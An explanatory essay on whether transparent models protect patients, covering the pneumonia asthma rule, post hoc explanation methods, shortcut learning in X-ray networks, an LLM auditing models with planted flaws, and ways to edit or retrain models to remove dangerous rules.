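GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only write code to send invented patients to a model and read the predictions, without seeing any graphs or weights, so even the transparent models were black boxes to it. The researchers used a program to grade its reports by rules they had fixed in advance.

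GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it put the planted flaw at the top of its list of problems. By this measure it did far better than Kaur's data scientists, but the flaws, data and instructions were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

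However, GPT-6 Astra's lists were long, and of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). It reported especially many for GA2Ms (22.5 per audit) because their curves consist of many small steps. Someone would still have to sort through these lists, and on a clean model the first item was often a false lead.

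The conditions also favoured the auditor. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it named the three kinds of problem to look for. The researchers also wrote a short script to check for the flaws using a list of established risk factors, and it found all 24. The flaws were large, too. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest reversal, of a visual and spatial disorder whose true effect on the log-odds of death was 0.29. The asthma effect in the pneumonia records is smaller, an odds ratio of 0.8, or a change of 0.22 in the log-odds. The test therefore gives little reason to be confident that a language model would catch a reversal as small as the asthma one if it hadn't already heard of it.

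Plausible rules would be even harder to detect. In the earlier invented example, 8% of asthmatics die in hospital and 20% would die at home, a gap of about 1 in log-odds, which is about the size of the shift Liu and Yang planted. But they added their shift to the model's existing predictions, which made the subgroup stand out from similar patients. The asthma model has no added shift to find. It contains only the difference between asthmatics and other inpatients, about 0.35 in log-odds in the invented example, and queries can't recover the risk at home because the model never learned it.

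### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether transparency protects patients, researchers would have to compare reviewers who can read a model with reviewers who cannot. They would also need to know which rules are harmful, which is hard to learn from real records because they rarely show what would have happened under different care. Researchers could instead simulate the outcomes by keeping real patients' findings, writing a formula for how each patient fares with and without treatment, and training models on the simulated outcomes under usual care.

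Some of the models would contain a rule as absurd as the asthma rule, others a harmful rule with the expected sign, and others no harmful rule. Doctors who knew the disease well would receive either a transparent model's graphs or only a black-box model's test results, chosen at random. Each would decide whether the hospital should use the model, and those with graphs would also name any rule they objected to. The decision has to be the main measure because doctors without graphs can't name a rule. Without the harmless models, a doctor who rejected every model would seem to have spotted all the dangerous ones.

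The study would need to be large to test whether graphs help doctors catch plausible but dangerous rules. Suppose 20% of doctors reject a dangerous model when they see only its test results. If graphs raise that to 60% for an absurd rule, a little over 20 doctors in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If graphs raise it only to 30% for a plausible rule, the study would need about 290 in each group, with one decision per doctor.

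Existing studies each have part of this design:

| Study | Readers | Faults known in advance | Black-box comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 laypeople | One overvalued input | Yes, with identical predictions |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | 12 doctors | Four graphs that a team judged to contradict medical knowledge | No |
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists, then a survey of 197 people | Tampered data | Only a black box with SHAP |
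| Liu and Yang | One language model | 24 planted flaws | All models open to queries only |

None of the four studies varied how plausible the harmful rules were while holding their size fixed. Liu and Yang's study comes closest in its use of planted flaws and clean controls, and its models, flaws and judging code are public. Another team could show the same GA2Ms as graphs to one group of stroke doctors and give a second group only the test scores.

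## Can hidden rules be found in a black box after it is trained?

Liu and Yang's auditor found 23 of 24 planted flaws by querying the models, without access to their inner workings. If such searches worked in general, a hospital could choose the most accurate model available and then check it for dangerous rules. The pneumonia team would have had much less reason to give up its neural network.

A post hoc explanation describes a black-box model's behaviour using a separate method after training. People use these explanations to check for patterns they already suspect and to look for patterns nobody suspects. Checking is much easier because the tester knows which input to change. But the pneumonia team worried mainly about rules nobody suspected, and a method that is good at confirming suspected patterns may be poor at finding those rules.

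### How the methods work

A saliency map shows which parts of an input a model's prediction is most sensitive to. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the model's score would change if a single pixel of an image were slightly brighter. It repeats this for every pixel and displays the results as a heatmap over the image.

A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. In layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, a program starts from the network's output and works backwards, sharing out each unit's score among the units that fed into it. Every pixel ends up with a share R, and the shares add up to the output:

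R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x)

A score's sensitivity to a feature can differ from that feature's contribution to the score. Suppose a model adds −0.22 × asthma to a patient's score. The score is equally sensitive to asthma for every patient, but asthma contributes −0.22 to the score of a patient who has it and nothing to anyone else's. Someone who reads only the contributions for patients without asthma won't see the rule.

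A surrogate is a simple, readable model that imitates the black box. A global surrogate does this across a whole dataset, and a local surrogate does it around a single case, such as one patient. To build a local surrogate, a program makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, collects the black box's predictions for them, and fits a small linear formula to the results.

Apart from global surrogates, these methods explain one prediction at a time, and the reader has to generalise. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how unreliable this can be, using a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48, where 1 is the maximum, and "for" had almost none. Other words often broke the rules a reader might infer from this example, that strongly positive words always push the prediction up and that filler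 words don't matter. Only 3.1% of the words more positive than "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48 or more, and more than a third of filler words had an attribution too large to ignore.

The reader also has to look at the right cases. If a rule affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 100 explanations has about a 10% chance of including anyone it affects. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 explanations. A GAM has a graph for the condition no matter how rare it is, although the graph may be far down the list.

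### The tag in the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. The paper compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image and applies a linear rule. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision scores of 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

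The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but on some images the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the collection.

Lapuschkin and his co-authors then tested the suspicion by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the same classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's predictions.

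Here the suspicion came from the heatmap itself. The held-out test could not have revealed the pattern, because its photographs had the same tags. This is evidence that a post hoc method can find an unknown pattern, but this one was easy to find. The tag was visible, it was usually in the same place, and anyone can see that it isn't part of a horse. One horse picture in five had a tag, so a reader who looks at ten of them has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag.

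The neural network had also learned a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. The network needed square images, so a program padded the borders by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane images, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this only after they wrote a program to group similar heatmaps. The aeroplane heatmaps formed unusually distinct groups, which led the researchers to examine the borders. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

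Sorting reduces the amount to read. For horses, it produced four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. A person still has to look at each group and recognise that something is wrong.

The researchers argue that without such methods the tag would probably still be unknown. But ordinary testing might also have revealed it, since the older classifier would probably have done worse on horse photographs from a source that didn't use tags.

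### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

A test on outside data gave the first sign of a problem with a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

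The network also did worse on each training source separately than on the two combined, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A network that recognised only pneumonia probably would not do so much better on the mixture than on either part. The likely reason is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections but only 20% of the others. A model that ranked images only by source, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have had an AUC of 0.861.

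Zech and colleagues trained a second network to tell which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

The heatmaps came from the network trained to recognise hospitals, so they don't show what the pneumonia network used, although people often retell this as a case of heatmaps catching a pneumonia network that relied on tokens. Nor was the token necessary for recognising a hospital. Zech and his co-authors divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Hospitals differ in how they take, process and compress images, and these differences can affect the whole picture. Covering up a token seen in a heatmap would therefore have left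 most of the problem in place.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the pneumonia networks. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The network relied more on which hospital an image came from when that was a better predictor of the diagnosis.

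During the covid pandemic, several groups reported networks that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) questioned whether such systems were robust in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Using post hoc explanations, they showed that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The networks also failed when tested in new hospitals. The researchers blame the way the training images were collected, which they say created a nearly ideal setting for learning shortcuts.

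They also warn that good results on outside data do not prove that a network relies on signs of disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air around it. In an example from Zech and his co-authors, a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. This would work at any hospital that treats the condition in the same way, but it would fail for untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. Like the asthma rule, this pattern comes from usual care, so data from another hospital may contain it too.

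### A test with planted signals

The horse case shows that a post hoc method can find an unknown pattern, but people rarely publish the searches that find nothing. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how well the methods work by planting spurious patterns, which predict the outcome in the data for reasons unrelated to the task.

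The researchers used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, which the network sorted into age groups. In each experiment, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the signal, they added it to clean images that the network had placed in other classes. They classified the network as faulty if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

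Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attributions, in four versions. Three of them (input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) gave similar results. The fourth, guided backpropagation, behaved differently.
- Concept activation (TCAV), where the user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method estimates how much the network's prediction depends on it.
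- Training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

For the attributions, they scored how similar two heatmaps looked. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range of scores for the hospital tag across the three sets of images.

| Heatmaps compared | Desired score | Three similar methods | Guided backpropagation |
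|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | High | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Faulty and normal networks on clean images | Low | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Faulty and normal networks on tagged images | Low | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | Low | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps could confirm a suspected tag. More worryingly, the last row shows that they also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, every method scored at least 0.73 on this measure. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test further, and Lapuschkin and his co-authors were right to edit the pictures before drawing a conclusion. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and the attributions showed it poorly even when the researchers knew it was there.

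The second row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and his colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this person. But for three of the four methods, the faulty network's heatmaps were only weakly similar to the normal network's, by their own rule of thumb. That difference may not help in practice, since someone with only one network has nothing to compare it with, but it makes the row less decisive than the paper's conclusion suggests. The setting is also a hard one, because it assumes the person hasn't looked at training images from the tagged class, which would show the tag.

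TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for the faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. The training point ranking showed more images with the signal when the network was faulty, but only if the user already knew which image to check.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

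| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating below the middle of the scale, only when they had both TCAV and a warning. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV results still rated the faulty model lower than the normal one, at 3 rather than 4. A rating of 3 suggests some doubt, but probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. The study had no group with a transparent model, so it can't show that such a group would have done better. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues also missed most faults when they could read the graphs.

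The results are compatible with the horse case. Heatmaps can reveal a visible signal if the reader looks at images that contain it and realises it doesn't belong there. They are much less useful for a signal that is rare, faint or spread across the image.

### Searching for groups of errors

Another approach is to look for cases where a model goes wrong. A blindspot is a group of images that share a recognisable feature, such as containing zebras, and on which a classifier does much worse than on others. A blindspot discovery program takes a classifier and a set of labelled images, converts each image into a list of numbers, and looks for clusters with many errors. A person then works out what the images in each cluster have in common, without having to guess the pattern beforehand.

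Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four such programs on classifiers with blindspots they had created by mislabeling certain training images. In the first experiment, 100 classifiers had to decide whether simple computer-drawn scenes contained a square. The best program, their own PlaneSpot, found 88% of the blindspots, and the other three found between 43% and 79%.

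On real photographs, PlaneSpot found 48% of the planted blindspots and the others found 9%, 14% and 38%, even though the researchers had made the criterion easier. To find a blindspot in the drawings, a program had to return groups in which at least 80% of the images came from the blindspot and which together covered at least 80% of it. For the photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The programs did worse on classifiers with several blindspots, and most did worse on narrow blindspots, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones. The real photographs probably also contained natural blindspots, which the 48% doesn't count.

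Even a perfect program of this kind would miss the asthma rule, because it can only find groups on which the model makes errors in the available data. A model that has learned the rule predicts asthmatics' deaths correctly, so it does well on them by any measure Plumb and colleagues could apply to the records. The program would be more likely to find a model's reliance on the horse tag, since untagged horses could form a group with many errors.

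### Training a transparent model to imitate the black box

For tabular data, the closest alternative to a transparent model is a transparent global surrogate. A program runs many patients' records through the black box, then fits a GAM to its predictions instead of to the patients' actual outcomes. Researchers call this method distillation, with the black box as the teacher and the GAM as the student. A reader can study the student's curves and check on new patients how closely its predictions match the teacher's.

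In its COMPAS audit, *Distill-and-Compare* compared such a student with a second GAM fitted to the actual outcomes. The comparison works when the black box departs from the data. But a network that had learned the asthma rule would match the data, so asthma would lower the predicted risk in both GAMs and the comparison would show nothing unusual. To find the rule, someone would have to read the student's graph for asthma and know that the rule was dangerous.

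The student can reveal only the rules it can imitate. If a network had learned a rule that depends on a combination of three conditions, like the invented one from earlier, a GA2M student's curves might be completely flat. Its predictions would then differ from the network's, so the reader would know that the student had missed something, but not what it was.

A rare rule may not even cause a noticeable mismatch. Suppose that the teacher lowers the predicted risk by 20 percentage points for one patient in 1,000 and the student misses this completely. The mean squared difference between them is

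0.001 × 0.2² = 0.00004

which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.6 percentage points. Most readers would consider that an excellent imitation. They can partly guard against the problem by listing the patients for whom the student and teacher disagree most, which would put these patients at the top if the student was accurate elsewhere.

Distillation might still have answered much of the pneumonia team's question. Tan and colleagues later trained additive student models to imitate newer pneumonia networks, and the students were about as accurate as the networks. With a student like that in the 1990s, the team could have graphed approximately how its network used each of the 46 findings, including asthma and chest pain.

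### Searching a network's internal features

Recent work looks for suspicious patterns in a network's internal activity. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) tested this on the chest tube problem in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They built a training set of 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a tube and half showing neither, so the tube predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A simple classifier used the output of a larger network that had already learned to process X-rays.

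To break that output into readable parts, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of internal activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 12,288. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without, then asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to describe each one and rate how likely it was to be a spurious cue. Claude had no labels showing which patients had tubes.

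Claude Opus 5.5 gave 38 features a score of at least 8 out of 10. Some responded to chest tubes, and others to heart monitor leads, text printed on the image, or the image's border. The researchers used these features to train a classifier that relied less on them. In several cases, its accuracy in the worst of four patient groups matched or exceeded that of a classifier trained on balanced data, which reached 56.0%. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data reached 33.3%.

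This method goes further than a heatmap because it proposes candidate patterns that nobody has listed in advance. But the search wasn't completely blind, because Fel and colleagues instructed the language model to look for medical equipment as well as anything else that wasn't evidence of the disease. They also used tube labels to balance the images from which they calculated the correction, and to choose its settings. With only 25 patients in each test group, a score of 14 out of 25 (56%) has a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%, so the comparison with balanced training is very uncertain. The study also doesn't report how many spurious cues the language model missed, which would require a full list of them.

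### When a search can replace a readable model

For a table with a few dozen named columns, searching a black box after training can reveal nearly as much as a transparent model would. A tester can vary each entry, train a transparent student model to imitate the black box, and show doctors much the same graphs a GAM would produce. If the student imitates the black box well, a common rule about a single finding, such as asthma, should be visible in both sets of graphs. Doctors would still have to recognise the danger, and a plausible but dangerous rule would be equally hard to catch in either.

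Finding no dangerous rules is less reassuring in a black box than in a transparent model. The pneumonia GA2M has 56 terms, and someone who has read them all has seen everything the model can do, even if they misjudged some of it. A search of a black box covers only what the student model could reproduce or what the queries tested. The rest of the black box could still contain a rule for a rare combination of findings, and no standard method can quantify that chance.

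For images, however, a model with one curve per pixel would be unreadable, so there is no simple transparent model to use instead. The practical choice is whether to search the black box for hidden rules. Several methods that take little effort can complement each other: tests at other hospitals, sorted heatmaps, edited images, and separate scores for different groups of patients. In the chest tube experiment, the classifier's 33.3% accuracy in its worst group was a clear warning, even without an explanation method. But the researchers could calculate that score only because someone had already suspected the tubes and labelled them.

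## Is a surprising rule wrong, and does removing it make the model safe?

The asthma rule was right about the inpatients in the database, and nobody has shown that it was wrong about asthmatics at home. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that asthmatics have "much higher risk (if not hospitalized)", but their data had no patients at home and they cited no other study. The belief came from the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor and may well have been right. But later studies of hospital patients have often found lower risk among asthmatics too, and intensive care doesn't explain it very well.

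### Do asthmatics with pneumonia die less often?

*The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) used records of all hospital stays in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010. It compared 2,700 adults who had pneumonia and asthma with pneumonia patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease and entered hospital in the same month. In hospital, 1.4% of the asthmatics died, compared with 4.8% of the others. The asthmatics had more additional illnesses, which should have raised their death rate.

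Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, studied US inpatients with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections, adjusting for age, sex, race, income, hospital location and other illnesses. Asthmatics had lower odds of death than other patients (odds ratio 0.41), according to HealthDay's *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017). Zein and Erzurum, in a summary for their hospital (*Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis Related Mortality*), report that the main analysis covered 23,386 asthmatics and 203,603 other patients, and that asthmatics also had lower odds of entering intensive care (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.99).

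If hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, we would expect more of them there, not fewer. Practice may have changed between 1987 and 2012, so this doesn't show that the Pittsburgh doctors were wrong about their own time. The risk was also lower for each type of infection separately. People with asthma may notice breathing trouble early, but that probably wouldn't bring them to hospital sooner with a skin infection.

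Neither study adjusted for how severe the infection was on arrival. This matters because doctors may admit asthmatics with milder illness. Suppose that asthma has no effect on anyone's risk. Of 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other people with pneumonia, half of each group are severely ill and half mildly ill. Among the severely ill 20% die, and among the mildly ill 2% die. Hospitals admit all the severely ill, all the mildly ill asthmatics, and 40% of the other mildly ill people. The death rates among inpatients are then

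asthmatics: (100 + 10) / 1,000 = 11%

others: (100 + 4) / 700 = 14.9%

Asthma looks protective only because of which patients the hospitals admitted. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) did record severity. Its 139 asthmatics were younger and less severely ill on arrival than the other pneumonia patients, and they died at a similar rate. But if 5% of patients died, 139 asthmatics would include only about seven deaths, too few to rule out a sizeable difference in death rates.

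The 1980s records also suggest that severity matters. In the models fitted to them, which include vital signs and blood tests, the odds ratio for asthma is 0.8. It is 0.28 when calculated from the Swiss death rates, which take no account of severity. The two populations differ in many other ways, but we would expect this gap if asthmatics tend to be less ill when they enter hospital.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covered only patients with severe sepsis who were already in intensive care, so admission to intensive care could not by itself explain a difference between them. Over 28 days, patients with stable asthma died at about two-thirds the rate of patients without asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Patients having an asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, although that estimate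 is very imprecise. The pneumonia database recorded a history of asthma as a single yes-or-no entry, so a model could not use it to distinguish stable asthma from an attack.

Treatments other than intensive care could still explain part of the pattern. According to the review *ARDS and corticosteroids*, corticosteroids reduce deaths in severe pneumonia, and in one trial the corticosteroid hydrocortisone lowered 28-day mortality from 12% to 6%. Doctors also give corticosteroids for asthma attacks, so some asthmatics may have received an effective pneumonia treatment because of their asthma. None of the 46 findings in the pneumonia data records a medicine, so a model trained on them can't be used to test this.

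Dusemund and colleagues tried to test whether asthmatics did better because they received care earlier. Heart failure patients should also seek help early and receive close attention, but 12.5% of those with pneumonia died, compared with 9.4% of their controls. The researchers concluded that earlier care probably did not explain the asthmatics' advantage. This evidence is indirect because heart failure is itself dangerous and, as they point out, doctors may mistake pneumonia for a heart problem.

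Studies of other lung infections have mixed results on whether asthmatics fare better than other patients. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) found that 11.2% of asthmatics needed intensive care or died, compared with 19.8% of other patients. For covid-19, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* combined seven studies and found no clear difference in mortality between patients with and without asthma. In *Association of asthma comorbidity with poor prognosis of coronavirus disease 2019*, which used Korean data, asthmatics had higher odds of dying even after adjustment (odds ratio 1.45).

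None of these studies establishes whether treatment explains the whole difference in pneumonia deaths. That would take good measurements of both severity on arrival and treatment afterwards. The answer matters because the possible explanations have different consequences for a patient at home:

| Why asthmatics might die less often in hospital | What would happen at home |
|---|---|
| Intensive care or closer monitoring | They would lose the advantage |
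| Corticosteroids for their asthma | They would keep it only if doctors prescribed the drugs at home |
| Earlier arrival | They would probably keep some of it |
| Admission with milder pneumonia | Their risk would match that of other mildly ill patients |
| A stronger immune response, as Zein and colleagues suggest | They would probably keep it |

### When experts reject a true pattern

According to Caruana, the Pittsburgh doctors did not call the link between asthma and lower risk false. The 2015 paper makes this less clear with its statement that models "incorrectly learn" that asthma lowers risk.

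A doctor could also reject the rule by confusing the risk of catching pneumonia with the risk of dying from it. Asthma does seem to make people more likely to catch pneumonia. *Identifying the associated risks of pneumonia in COPD patients* cites a Dutch study in which young adults with asthma had 2.69 times the odds. *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011) found that asthmatics were more likely to develop this disease, but found no significant difference in its severity. The study included only 11 asthmatics, so it could have missed a difference. Nothing suggests that the Pittsburgh doctors confused the two risks, but reviewers of other models could easily make the same mistake.

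Rejecting a safe rule can also harm patients. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home. Still, a needless admission is usually a much smaller mistake than a preventable death, so the team was right to block the rule on the evidence it had. Blocking it was a precaution against an unknown risk, and the data can't establish that it corrected an error.

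### Five ways to repair the model

The 2015 paper mentions several repairs: deleting the asthma term, redrawing it, removing asthma from the inputs, retraining without the asthmatics, or recording them all as deaths. Their effects are easiest to compare in the earlier invented example, where 8% of 1,000 asthmatics and 11% of 9,000 other inpatients die. Suppose also that 1,000 of these patients wheeze, that 800 of those who wheeze have asthma, and that wheezing itself doesn't affect risk.

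If the team removes the asthma column and retrains, the model can still use wheezing:

wheezing patients: (800 × 8% + 200 × 11%) / 1,000 = 8.6%

other patients: (200 × 8% + 8,800 × 11%) / 9,000 = 10.9%

Doctors who send home everyone below 10% would now send home 800 asthmatics, along with 200 people who wheeze for other reasons. If 20% of the asthmatics sent home die, as before, 160 of the 800 would die instead of 64. Removing the column would prevent only 24 of the original model's 120 extra deaths. It would also make the rule harder to recognise, because "wheezing lowers risk" doesn't remind a reader of asthmatics in intensive care.

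When the data has columns for both asthma and wheezing, the asthma term can account for the whole effect and the wheezing term for none of it. Setting the asthma term to zero then removes the pattern. Caruana therefore advises keeping such a variable and editing what the model learned from it, and he gives the same advice for race and gender.

| Model | Risk for wheezing asthmatics | Risk for other wheezing patients | Who goes home | Additional deaths among asthmatics |
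|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 11% | 1,000 asthmatics | 120 |
| Asthma term set to zero | 10.7% | 10.7% | Nobody | 0 |
| Asthma column removed, then retrained | 8.6% | 8.6% | 1,000 wheezing patients | 96 |
| Retrained without asthmatics | 11% | 11% | Nobody | 0 |
| Asthmatics recorded as deaths | Near 100% | 11% | Nobody | 0 |

None of these models predicts the 20% risk that asthmatics would have at home. Setting the term to zero or retraining without asthmatics prevents the deaths here only because everyone's predicted risk is close to the cut-off. In real data, a young asthmatic with good blood tests might have a predicted risk of 4% after either repair and be sent home.

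Deleting the term is simple because the program has centred it on zero. In a model where 10% of patients have asthma and the odds ratio is 0.8, the term subtracts 0.201 from an asthmatic's log-odds and adds 0.022 to everyone else's. If two patients differ only in asthma and have predicted risks of 8.2% and 10%, both get 9.8% after the deletion. But part of the asthma effect may remain in the wheezing curve, since training often divides an effect among related inputs. Heat maps that include asthma also need checking.

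**Redrawing the term** lets an expert make asthma raise the risk, but the expert has to choose by how much. Suppose an asthmatic would have a 5% risk without asthma. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the model predicts 7.3% and the patient goes home, while with 2.5 it predicts 11.6% and the patient stays. Either ratio could seem reasonable to a doctor, who can't tell from the inpatient records which is closer to the truth.

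**Retraining without asthmatics** avoids the wheezing problem, because the remaining patients who wheeze have the ordinary 11% risk. But the model then applies curves learned from other people to asthmatics, whose breathing rate or blood oxygen may mean something different. In a neural network, if asthma is 0 for everyone in training, the errors never change the weights on that input, so they can stay at their random starting values. An asthmatic's prediction would then depend partly on chance. The team would also have to remove the asthma input, or not use the model for asthmatics and let doctors decide about them as before.

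**Recording asthmatics as deaths** makes the model recommend admission for nearly all of them, however mild their pneumonia. If the asthma column were missing, the model would give every wheezing patient, including the 200 without asthma, a risk of (800 + 22) / 1,000 = 82.2%. The output would also no longer be a probability of death, so an insurer or a doctor explaining a prognosis could not use it.

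### Editing curves by hand

GAM Changer lets users edit GAMs in a web browser without writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues, who include Caruana and two physicians, describe it in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, or replace it with a straight line. Another tool replaces the selected part with the rising curve closest to it, giving more weight to ranges with more patients.

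The program has several safeguards. After each edit, it recalculates accuracy for all patients or a chosen group, and shows what else the affected patients have in common. For example, it shows that an edit for very old patients affects more women than men. Users can record their reasons and undo changes in the edit history, and they must confirm every edit before saving the model.

One of the physicians used GAM Changer on a model trained on 26,564 children to predict whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.865 before editing. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were. The physician also smoothed several small dips at higher temperatures, out of concern that a dip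 could keep the model from raising an alarm and a child could die as a result.

Those edits are cautious because they mostly raise the predicted risk, but another edit lowered it. The physician replaced a peak in the curve near 96°F with a straight line because there was no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be at higher risk than one at 95°F. If the peak was real for a reason nobody had thought of, the edited model would be less likely to flag those children.

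Wang and colleagues also accepted a strange feature of the model, in which risk was lowest at about five breaths per minute below the normal rate for the child's age. They thought this made sense because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the official normal range suggests. The patients were children, so the explanation doesn't directly apply, although the normal ranges for children might have the same fault.

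Editing a model can also erase a useful clue. The main example in *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) is the pneumonia age curve, which doctors smooth so that risk rises gradually between ages 81 and 87. This removes the jump at 86, which may be a sign that doctors treated the oldest patients differently. Caruana and colleagues had proposed training on another sample to see whether the jump persisted. A hospital that smooths the curve first may never ask whether its oldest patients receive worse care.

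No published study seems to compare how patients fared under a model before and after edits like these. Wang and colleagues tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, who found it easy to use, but this doesn't show their edits made models safer. The closest measurement of the effect on accuracy comes from the 2015 pneumonia study. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous measurements with ranges chosen by medical experts, the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01.

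### Penalising a neural network for using an input

Nobody can redraw one curve in a neural network, but it is possible to discourage the network from using an input during training. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, uses the pneumonia case to motivate such a method. Training minimises

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (A × slope)² + λ₂ × Σ (weight)²

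The slope measures how quickly the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, taken over the possible outcomes, changes with an input. An expert sets A to 1 where an input should not matter for a particular patient, and to 0 elsewhere. The first sum covers all patients and inputs. If the expert marks asthma for everyone, the network is penalized whenever a small change in the asthma entry would change its prediction. The last sum is a standard penalty on large weights.

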